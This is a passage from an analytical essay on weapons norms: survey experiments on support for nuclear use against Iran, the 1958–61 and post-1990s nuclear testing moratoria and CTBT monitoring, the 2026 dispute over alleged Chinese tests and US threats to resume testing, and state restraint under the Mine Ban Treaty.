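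Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post on the findings, argued that officials would not have answered the same way as the public. It noted that virtually nobody in Washington was talking seriously about using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran, whereas some policymakers fifty years earlier had thought preventive nuclear war a good option. The post went too far in doubting that anyone had seriously discussed tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, because Powell's staff studied them at Cheney's request. Its main point, that the public may be a poor guide to officials, has shaped much of the later research.

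### Truman's choice, moved to Iran

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave a representative sample of Americans a harder choice, which they modelled on the one Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario the United States is at war with Iran. It can continue a ground invasion that will kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or it can drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six per cent preferred the bomb. Even when the bomb would kill two million people, nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of the strike. (Approving of a president's decision is easier than choosing it oneself, so the two percentages measure different things.)

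Another group read instead about a conventional bombing raid that would also kill 100,000 Iranians, and 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion, according to Sagan and Valentino's later reply to critics, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* Making the weapon nuclear therefore lowered support for the strike by 11 percentage points. This small drop is about as close as one survey can get to measuring an objection to the weapon itself.

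The experiment is better evidence about the rule against killing civilians, which two-thirds of respondents were willing to break with ordinary bombs. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that 84 per cent of those who supported the strike held Iran's leaders morally responsible for the civilian deaths, because Iran had started the war. Almost 70 per cent also put some of the blame on the civilians.

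CISAC's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president". Washington Monthly objects that the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the fictional scenario never gave an opinion. A real plan of this kind would violate so many laws and agreements that foreign policy experts would probably denounce it as soon as it was proposed, and voters would hear their objections. This criticism seems fair, because the scenario measures people's first reactions, before any public argument has started.

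Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize both studies for relying on invented scenarios without real political stakes. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. This made the politics more realistic but made it harder to tell whether respondents were judging a nuclear policy or the candidate who proposed it.

Americans' answers are not unusual. *Kettles of hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) describes a similar experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use, the French were about as willing as the Americans, and the British were clearly more reluctant than the Americans.

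The choice of enemy makes a larger difference. Smetana and colleagues cite two studies that found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, one of which surveyed Japanese and South Koreans as well as Americans. They also cite evidence of low American support for using nuclear weapons first against Russia. Unlike al-Qaeda and the Iran of the scenario, North Korea and Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these surveys probably partly measure fear of retaliation.

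### Weapon type and civilian deaths

People use the word "taboo" for two different rules. One forbids using nuclear weapons, however few people they kill. The other forbids killing large numbers of civilians by any means, and applies to nuclear weapons only because they usually do this. A small warhead aimed at a remote military base would break the first rule but might not break the second. If the public cares only about civilian deaths, it could come to accept the use of accurate low-yield nuclear weapons.

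In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tried to separate the two rules with a conjoint experiment on a sample of Americans. They described military strikes and randomly varied the type of weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success at the same time. With enough answers, this design shows how much each feature matters when the others stay the same.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect, though the chance of success also mattered. According to the summary in Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians even when these were less likely to succeed. They also preferred some weapons to others, with cyber attacks ranked first, even when deaths and effectiveness were equal. So the public seems to object to some categories of weapon as such, as the State Department planners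 who rejected Samuel Cohen's designs did in 1965.

These respondents seem much more merciful than those in the Iran study, probably partly because the three features did not include the deaths of American soldiers. People who would accept less military success to spare foreign civilians may be unwilling to lose 20,000 of their own troops to do so.

### How much the wording matters

Telling people about the law or the effects of the bomb reduces their support for using it. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran scenario and reminded some respondents of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians, which lowered support for bombing the city. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear explosion also reduced support. According to a digest by the War Prevention Initiative, people changed their minds for both moral and self-interested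 reasons. Respondents with military experience approved of conventional strikes more than others did, but of nuclear strikes less. Koch and Wells still concluded that "the nuclear taboo, if it exists, is fragile", because it took a description of the aftermath to bring out the objection.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American deaths rose. Comparing a strike with a deadlier alternative had a similar effect. Someone appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians may come to support it as the lesser evil when the alternative would kill millions. The effects were strongest among people with punitive attitudes. The study attributes them partly to "psychic numbing", the tendency for feelings about victims not to grow in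 proportion to their number.

Support clearly depends on how the question is worded, so 56 per cent is not the share of Americans who favour nuclear war. The lower figures found when respondents are first told about international law are not neutral either, because every scenario involves a choice to include the law or leave it out. Still, answers that change this easily are evidence against a taboo in the strict sense, since people who would never consider nuclear use should not start to support it when the projected casualties go up.

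Unsettled opinion would also explain why surveys seem to contradict each other. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) sets the Iran result beside another study, in which 65 per cent of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the UN treaty that prohibits them. The article also reports a new survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, many of which academics had rarely or never polled on nuclear issues. Respondents commonly supported both nuclear deterrence and nuclear disarmament. These views are compatible, since a person can want a world without nuclear weapons and still want their country to keep its weapons until then. The survey was not an experiment, so it can show that people hold both views but not why.

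Nearly all the well-known experiments predate Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine. A 2026 conference paper, *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, repeats several of them with 13,200 participants and includes paired experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. Its abstract does not report which way opinion moved.

### American troops and veterans

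Charli Carpenter, who runs the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is more optimistic about public opinion. In her lab's surveys, 83 per cent of Americans consider the use of nuclear weapons a violation of international law, a share that has not changed since 2017. Together with the Iran study, this suggests that many people would support an act they believe to be illegal. But on Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account, a norm is eroding when people stop calling violations of it violations, and most Americans still call nuclear use a violation.

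Carpenter's lab has also polled veterans and serving soldiers, who would have to carry out a nuclear order. They were about as likely as other Americans to say that nuclear attacks on populated areas are unlawful. Only 31 per cent thought the president should be able to launch a nuclear weapon whenever he decides it is necessary. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the share who said nuclear weapons should be used only in "extreme and limited circumstances" rose from 48 to 61 per cent. The share who said the United States should never use them stayed at 21 per cent.

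A real crisis therefore made these respondents more cautious, while the invented crises in the experiments generally did not. But only the 21 per cent hold a taboo in the full sense. The larger group would restrict nuclear use to emergencies, and a president who wanted to use the bomb would describe the situation as one. The poll also asked about general principles, and respondents in the Iran study gave up a principle when 20,000 American lives were at stake.

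### Officials and war games

During the Cold War, senior American officials took part in many war games that included possible nuclear war. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the declassified records. The players decided against nuclear attacks, partly to avoid nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. These records are useful evidence because, as the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* notes, the public does not decide whether to launch.

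Of the three main reasons, only concern for reputation suggests a norm. Moral conviction is not one of the three, although McNamara and Rusk later claimed to have felt it. The players may have thought nuclear use was wrong but made only arguments that sounded professional.

Organisers almost never ran the same war game scenario twice, so researchers can't compare versions as they can in a survey experiment. Officials might also have held back because casually destroying a city in front of colleagues could damage their careers. A real president would face the same pressure from a much larger audience as well as from colleagues.

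Smetana and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones, asking them to imagine advising their president or prime minister. In one scenario, their leader has publicly threatened a nuclear response, and Iran then attacks bases in the Middle East with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 of their country's troops. Respondents could recommend a nuclear strike with a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, or a conventional strike with a moderate chance and less collateral damage. Some respondents read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 per cent opposed it.

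| Respondents | Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran: public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The increase among parliamentarians was not quite statistically significant, probably because there were so few of them. In the scenario where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion mattered less, and its effect was significant only among British government employees. When the officials read about a nuclear crisis between India and Pakistan, they also thought India was more likely to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the Indian public supported it.

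The left-hand column is also striking, because a third of the American employees were likely to recommend nuclear first use even though the public opposed it. President Bush faced a similar threat from Iraq in December 1990 and decided against a nuclear reply before any attack had happened. However, the respondents came from an online survey platform and held ordinary policy jobs, not positions on the National Security Council. The scenario also encouraged them to recommend nuclear use, because their leader had already threatened it and would lose face by not carrying out the threat.

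### Whose opinion restrains a president

The public surveys matter most if leaders avoid using nuclear weapons because voters would be outraged. Tannenwald considers public opinion one of the main constraints on American leaders. That constraint is weak if most voters would approve of a nuclear strike, and the results of Smetana and colleagues suggest that a supportive public could even push officials towards one. The norm could still restrain officials through their own beliefs. Smetana and colleagues cite earlier work that found elites were strongly averse to a nuclear strike even when it had major military advantages, although Press, Sagan and Valentino had suspected that elites might not differ much from the public.

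Surveys also count every respondent equally, while presidents give some people's views more weight than others. The opposition that worried Eisenhower and Nixon came from allied governments, people in Asia and organised protesters, all of whom cared far more about the issue than the average voter. A majority that mildly approves of a nuclear strike may count for less than a minority that protests in the streets, particularly if allies are threatening to leave the alliance. Experiments on one country's general public cannot measure this pressure from protesters and allies.

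The public's first reaction matters more when a president wants to use nuclear weapons and is looking for public support. Sagan and Valentino's respondents would probably give it, at least until they had heard from generals, allies and lawyers. A president can order a launch on his own authority and may not wait for those groups to speak.

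## Two pauses in nuclear testing: 1958 to 1961 and since the 1990s

Governments have twice stopped testing nuclear weapons for years without a treaty in force requiring it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped in the autumn of 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed less than three years later. The present pause began when the Soviet Union stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and it still held in December 2026. No state has openly carried out an explosive nuclear test since North Korea's on 3 September 2017, though American officials accuse China and Russia of very small secret tests and say that the United States will test again too.

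Mostly the same governments stopped testing both times, so the two pauses come closer to a controlled comparison than most pairs of norms do. Between the two pauses, states became much better at detecting tests, and the leading nuclear powers learned to maintain their weapons without exploding them. The Cold War also ended, so we cannot credit technology alone for the longer pause.

### The pause of 1958 to 1961

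By 1958 public fear of fallout had made testing a political problem for all three nuclear powers. In March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop. The United States and Britain continued testing until the end of October, when all three countries began negotiating a test ban in Geneva. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in early November and then stopped as well.

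The negotiators soon got stuck on verification. That summer, scientists from both sides had agreed that a network of about 170 control posts could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT). But American underground tests that October gave weaker signals than the scientists had assumed, and in 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The United States therefore wanted about twenty on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would spy and offered three.

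The promises behind the pause were limited. President Eisenhower's commitment expired at the end of 1959, and he then said the United States was free to test but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which was not part of the talks, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960, and this later gave Moscow an excuse to resume testing. A summit collapsed that May after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

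Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and exploded the first device on 1 September. It blamed French nuclear tests and Western threats during the Berlin crisis. The military reasons probably mattered at least as much, since the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles and its designers had new warheads they could not trust without testing.

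The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests in about two months. One of them, on 30 October, was the largest human-made explosion in history, at some 50 megatons, but the bomb was too heavy to be of much military use. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961 and atmospheric testing the following April. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

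Soviet laboratories must have been getting ready during the negotiations, because preparing fifty devices takes more than a few weeks. Many American officials concluded that an unverified moratorium was a trap, and the United States has kept some ability to resume testing ever since. The pause may also have made the surge in testing worse, because designers on both sides had been saving up ideas for three years.

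The three powers did agree to a ban where they could verify compliance from a distance. Their Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the nuclear powers then kept testing underground to develop new weapons.

### How the present pause formed

The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, and Russia dates its moratorium from that year. The United States carried out its last, code-named Divider, in September 1992. The next was to be Icecap, a joint test with Britain. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) describes the Icecap tower as nearly ready for use when Congress imposed a moratorium. The tower still stands in the Nevada desert.

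The 1992 law banned American tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. Several states have done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), so the ban lapsed. For most of its duration, the American pause has therefore depended on each president's decision to continue it.

Governments meanwhile negotiated a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. In 1995 the members of the NPT agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to conclude the ban by 1996. France and China each finished a last series of tests before stopping. The Geneva conference that drafted the ban works by consensus, and India refused to agree, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

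The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because its drafters required ratification by 44 named states, all those with nuclear weapons or the means to make them, and nine have not ratified. The rule was supposed to ensure that the ban covered every state that mattered, but it gave each of the 44 a veto and has left the inspection system unusable for thirty years.

President Clinton signed the treaty on the first day, but the US Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 48 votes to 51, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests, or that the United States could trust its warheads indefinitely without exploding some of them.

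| State | Last explosive test | Test ban treaty, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1990 (as the Soviet Union) | Signed; withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| France | 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |
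| Israel | None confirmed | Signed, not ratified |

States that have signed the treaty but not ratified it still have a legal duty not to act against its purpose. Tonga joined in July 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 188.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

The first challenge to the new norm came in May 1998, when India tested nuclear weapons and Pakistan followed less than three weeks later. Neither had signed the treaty, but other governments still treated the tests as a breach. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned both countries, and the United States and Japan cut off aid. India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium that year, and both have kept to them.

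Washington lifted most of its sanctions on India and Pakistan within about three years. In 2008 the main nuclear exporting countries agreed to trade with India although it was outside the NPT, but India had to repeat its promise not to test. Both countries kept their nuclear weapons, mainly on the condition that they not test again. The norm failed to prevent their tests, but it seems to have turned both countries into observers of the moratorium, and no other nuclear power used their tests as an excuse to resume.

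North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. Each test brought further international condemnation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that even China and Russia supported. Spaulding (2026), in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, argues that testing has become a taboo, something only "bad actors" do. That is too strong, since officials in Washington and Moscow do discuss testing. Still, the current pause differs greatly from the first. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterwards. On 14 January 2026 the world reached its longest period without a known nuclear explosion since 1945, at eight years, four months and 11 days.

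### How the monitoring network detects a test

A commission in Vienna runs the test ban treaty's monitoring network and is preparing for the day when the treaty enters into force. The full network will have 337 stations and laboratories, of which more than 90 per cent are ready, and it uses four technologies:

- Seismic stations record waves travelling through the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the two produce different mixtures of waves.
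- Infrasound stations pick up sound too low for people to hear, which a large explosion in the air sends over thousands of kilometres.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen in the oceans, where sound travels so well that a few stations are enough.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some of them for xenon, a gas that can seep out of the ground after an underground test.

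Only radioactive traces prove that an explosion was nuclear. They may never appear, and nobody found any after North Korea's 2009 test. Analysts then have to rely on the seismic signal, which shows where and when the explosion happened and roughly how powerful it was.

The network was designed to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization in Vienna, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the threshold is now 500 tonnes. That is about one thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He said the network would probably become more sensitive but would never register yields near zero, because it was not built to do so. The network detected all six North Korean tests, according to a briefing for the 2026 NPT review conference (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026).

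A tester can make an explosion harder to detect by *decoupling* it, the method that worried the negotiators in 1959. In an ordinary underground test, the device is packed tightly in rock. The explosion crushes and melts the rock around it, and much of the shock travels outwards as seismic waves. If the device hangs in a large chamber instead, its energy spreads through the whole space before reaching the walls. The pressure on the walls is then low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, and the seismic waves are much weaker.

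The United States tested in Mississippi whether an underground cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion. In 1964 it exploded a 5-kiloton device in a salt dome, and in 1966 it exploded a 380-tonne device in the cavity left by the first. The second explosion's seismic signal was about seventy times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. In theory, that factor would hide a 35-kiloton explosion from a network with a 500-tonne detection threshold. In practice, the chamber would have to be enormous, satellites could see the excavated rock, and gas might leak. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences judged in 2002 that nobody could be confident of hiding more than one or two kilotons.

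If the network misses something, the treaty provides for consultations between states and, as a last resort, on-site inspection by an international team, but neither can happen until the treaty enters into force. The organization still practices inspections. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that 250 experts spent part of November 2026 in the Namibian desert looking for evidence of an imaginary test, in the third such exercise after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Russian experts took part. Russia also operates 32 of the network's stations and completed the last of them in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification.

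Detection has therefore improved greatly since 1958 for any test large enough to be useful to a country building its first bomb, but it remains poor for explosions of a few tonnes or less.

### How weapon states manage without explosions

In 1961 designers had to explode a new warhead to find out whether it worked. American scientists now assess existing warheads through the stockpile stewardship programme, which the Clinton administration set up in 1993.

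A modern warhead contains a hollow shell of plutonium surrounded by chemical explosives. The explosives squeeze the plutonium until each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one further atom to split, so the chain reaction grows and the weapon explodes. Scientists study the first part of this process through *subcritical experiments*, in which they use explosives on real plutonium, but in an amount or shape in which any chain reaction dies out. They record how the metal moves with X-rays and other instruments, and compare the results with their computer models' predictions.

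The models can then simulate the rest of the explosion. Scientists have checked them against records of the 1,054 tests that the United States counts as its own, and can use them to estimate how a warhead will behave after decades of ageing. The heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of American nuclear forces report to the president every year on the state of the arsenal. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), a former American official's argument against resumption, reports that in each of these annual reviews since 1996, the energy and defense secretaries have found no technical or military reason to resume explosive tests.

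The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by August 2025, and its weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The agency requested $4.2 billion for stockpile research, technology and engineering in the 2026 budget, $1.1 billion more than the year before. Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the experiments reveal more about ageing plutonium than exploding one warhead would. His organization campaigns against testing, but the weapons laboratories, which would receive much of the money if testing resumed, agree with him on this.

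Substitutes for testing, such as computer models, reduce the military value of another test, though by different amounts for different states. China carried out 45 tests, less than a twentieth of the American number, so it has far fewer old results to check its models against. It is also expanding its arsenal quickly. Rusten and Spaulding both believe the United States would lose by reopening the competition. India, Pakistan and North Korea have even less data than China. If only military value mattered, China would be the most likely of the five original nuclear powers to test openly. Rusten thinks China is very unlikely to go first while the United States and Russia hold back, which suggests that reputation and reciprocity also matter.

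Critics say that the laboratories cannot replace everything that tests provided. Some analysts expect new warhead designs to lead to demands for tests. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, raised a different objection in November 2026, which Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing* (2026) supports. He argues that earlier tests also showed which radios, vehicles and power equipment survived, and that the resulting models describe transistors thousands of times larger than today's. Luckey sells military electronics and so has an interest in the answer, but the gap in knowledge he describes may well be real. However, much of it concerns the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the earth, which the United States could not test directly without breaking the 1963 treaty. The armed forces can also expose equipment to strong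 pulses produced without a nuclear explosion.

Better computer simulations do less to weaken the case for testing when its purpose is political. In 2020, officials in President Trump's first administration discussed a test as a way to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms talks. Khrushchev's 50-megaton bomb had a similar purpose. A government that wants to frighten or impress others can't replace a nuclear explosion with a simulation that they won't notice.

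### The dispute over zero yield

The test ban treaty forbids "any nuclear explosion" without saying how small an explosion can be. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers at first wanted to allow themselves small tests but could not agree on how small. In 1995 they began to settle on zero. Under the zero-yield standard, a state may not produce a supercritical chain reaction, one that sustains itself and grows, of any size. Subcritical experiments are allowed.

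This is an excellent bright line because which side an experiment falls on is a matter of physics. But a violation is nearly impossible to detect from outside. In a *hydronuclear* experiment, a chain reaction begins to grow but releases less energy than the chemical explosives that started it. No seismometer can distinguish that from a permitted experiment. Someone with a neutron detector in the tunnel could, but states do not let each other in.

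The United States carried out several dozen hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos during the first pause, with Eisenhower's approval, mainly to check that warheads would not go off in an accident. The largest released less energy than a kilogram of TNT, and the public learned of them only in the 1980s. They would violate today's zero-yield standard. The State Department has said since 2019 that Russia has carried out experiments above zero yield, which Russia denies.

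The accusation against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China had prepared for tests of hundreds of tonnes. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test site that day. He argued that it was a single explosion rather than an earthquake or a mine blast (mines usually fire many charges in rapid succession). Yeaw put the yield at 10 tonnes, assuming that the device was in tight contact with hard rock, according to AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026). If China had decoupled the explosion as effectively as the Americans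 did in Mississippi, the true yield could have been about 700 tonnes.

China called the claim "outright lies" and an excuse for American testing. Floyd first said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at the alleged time. After Yeaw gave details, Floyd said the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

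Independent seismologists have not confirmed the American account. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, writes that respected scientific institutions have published statements agreeing with the organization in Vienna that the data do not conclusively show the events were nuclear. The data do not rule that out either. The United States may have other intelligence, and Yeaw said he believed more information would come. But the public evidence is two faint signals whose location and pattern do not quite match the accusation. Even if inspectors could go to Lop Nur now, they would arrive more than six years after the events.

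China and Russia both deny the charges instead of defending small tests as harmless. On Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account of norms, this is a fairly good sign, because a state that lies about a violation still recognizes the rule. Yeaw's remark on 23 February is more worrying. He hoped the allegations would start a discussion about "responsible nuclear testing behavior", and governments that discuss how to test responsibly have already dropped the idea that nobody should test.

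### The threats to resume

Russia weakened the treaty first, when President Putin signed a law withdrawing its ratification in November 2023. Russian officials said this matched the American position and promised to keep observing the moratorium for as long as the United States did.

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, which involved no nuclear explosions, so Trump may have meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads. Within days the energy secretary said publicly that the tests would be system tests and "non-critical" tests, without nuclear explosions.

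Other governments responded as if the threat was serious. Putin ordered his officials to prepare options for resuming tests, and his spokesman said that Russia would follow if the United States went first. China reaffirmed its own moratorium. That autumn the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the test ban treaty. It was the only country to vote against, while 168 countries, including Russia and China, voted in favour and three abstained.

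The energy secretary's reading did not settle the question. On 17 February 2026, less than two weeks after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, Yeaw said that the United States would return to testing. He said it would follow the standard China and Russia had already set, rather than go back to huge atmospheric explosions. AFP took this to mean very small tests (*US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges*, 2026). Yeaw gave no date and said that the president would decide. A week later, Russia's ambassador in Geneva warned of a "domino effect" for which Washington would be responsible.

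An internal NNSA planning document from the same month, which Kimball cites, includes carrying out the president's testing directive before the end of 2028, but it does not specify what kind of test. The date would be consistent with an explosive test, since the agency's target for resuming those is 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision. Much of that time is needed to meet safety and environmental rules, which the president could waive by declaring an emergency. Even so, other governments would probably have much more warning than they did in 1961.

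The United States took no active steps to resume explosive tests in 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech that Kimball gave in September. He believed that the White House was still exploring its options. On 30 September the NNSA set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment used radioactive tracers and a wide range of sensors to improve the detection of decoupled tests, the kind the agency accuses China of conducting. Russia had already questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024. A government cannot easily tell from satellite pictures whether another country is digging a tunnel for detection experiments or for secret nuclear tests.

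In April Floyd warned both sides, telling reporters that if any country tested, others would follow in a spiral that might never stop (Lederer, 2026, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*). He repeated the warning in November. Russia's position had not changed. Kommersant reported in September that the foreign ministry still promised to observe the moratorium, while the Novaya Zemlya site had orders to be ready. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out renewed testing, according to the Peruvian broadcaster Panamericana.

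The Russian promise depends on American restraint, and American officials cite alleged Russian and Chinese tests to justify their own plans. A false accusation could therefore end the pause as easily as a true one. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could use radiation detectors to confirm that each other's subcritical experiments produced no self-sustaining chain reaction. This would not require the treaty to enter into force or to win 67 votes in the Senate, which nobody expects it to do.

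In 2026, American and Chinese officials talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* cites a source saying the Chinese raised the idea first. The Americans were open to including test sites. By October the talks were still preliminary, and China continued to reject any discussion of limits on its arsenal.

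## Antipersonnel mines and the states outside the ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty took effect in 1999, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined it. Several of them still cut back on making, selling or laying antipersonnel mines for about twenty years, and political scientists came to treat the ban as a leading example of a norm that changed the behavior of states outside it. That restraint has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 and 2026, five members left the treaty, the first states to do so.

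### What the treaty forbids

The treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The victim sets it off by stepping on it or catching a tripwire. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines. They must also destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land within ten (many have asked for more time) and help survivors.

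Whether the treaty bans a mine depends on its trigger. Command-detonated mines, which a soldier fires by wire or switch when the enemy appears, are legal because somebody has looked at the target first. The American Claymore, which sprays steel balls, is therefore legal when a soldier fires it with a hand-held switch, but not when it is set off by a tripwire. Antivehicle mines are also legal. They usually need a vehicle's weight or magnetic disturbance to set them off, so a person can normally walk over one. However, the treaty lets them carry devices that explode when somebody tampers with the mine, and some of these are so sensitive that a passer-by could set them off.

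The campaign against antipersonnel mines grew out of the harm they did after wars ended. Most stay live indefinitely and can be set off by a farmer as easily as by a soldier. By the early 1990s they were causing tens of thousands of casualties a year, nearly all civilians, according to Just Security's *Undermining Norms* (2021).

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups, worked with mostly middle-sized states led by Canada to get the treaty written in about a year. They bypassed the usual disarmament conference in Geneva, where any state can block a text. The United States joined the final talks in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for an exception for Korea, a definition that would exempt bombs that scatter antipersonnel mines among antivehicle ones, and a right to leave the treaty in wartime. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign.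 The mixed bombs and the wartime exit both became important again in 2025 and 2026.

### How American policy moved towards the ban

American forces last used antipersonnel mines on a significant scale in the 1991 Gulf War. The only known use between then and 2025 was one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992 and making them in 1997. CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024) concludes that the United States followed most of the treaty's rules under five presidents. The country stayed out of the treaty mainly because the Department of Defense argued that it needed mines to defend South Korea.

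Policy moved back and forth during those years, mostly over what the armed forces could do in theory:

| Year | President | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Signs a law that halts exports |
| 1994 | Clinton | Calls at the United Nations for the "eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Rejects a ban, but starts to give up "persistent" mines, which stay live indefinitely |
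| 2014 | Obama | Rules out use outside Korea and the development of banned mines; orders the destruction of stocks not needed for Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, anywhere in the world; commanders can authorize them without the president |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores the Obama limits and forbids transfers |
| 2025 | Trump | Removes the 2022 limits and lets commanders decide again |

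The 2020 policy was a useful test because it removed the rule and left only habit and reputation to restrain the armed forces. Writing in Just Security a year later, the political scientist Adam Bower and a co-author found no sign that American forces had used antipersonnel mines or bought new ones. The stockpiled mines were running down because nobody could replace their batteries, and the new policy reserved them for "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Bower and his co-author note that the Pentagon finished its review in 2018 but announced the result only in 2020. They read the delay as reluctance to defy world opinion, which may be right, though government announcements are often late for routine reasons. Their article came only a year after the change, and the United States was not fighting a war in which mines would have helped it much.

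Other states outside the treaty held back too. China, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore and South Korea all declared moratoria on exports at some point, although some covered only certain types of mine. *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's annual report, recorded probable use by fifteen governments in 1999 and by only two, Myanmar and Russia, in 2009. By 2021, according to Bower and his co-author, Myanmar's was the only government still actively using antipersonnel mines.

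Part of this fall is due to wars ending rather than to norms, since a government at peace has little reason to lay mines. Angola signed the treaty in 1997 but kept laying mines until its civil war ended in 2002. Ethiopia and Eritrea stopped fighting each other in 2000.

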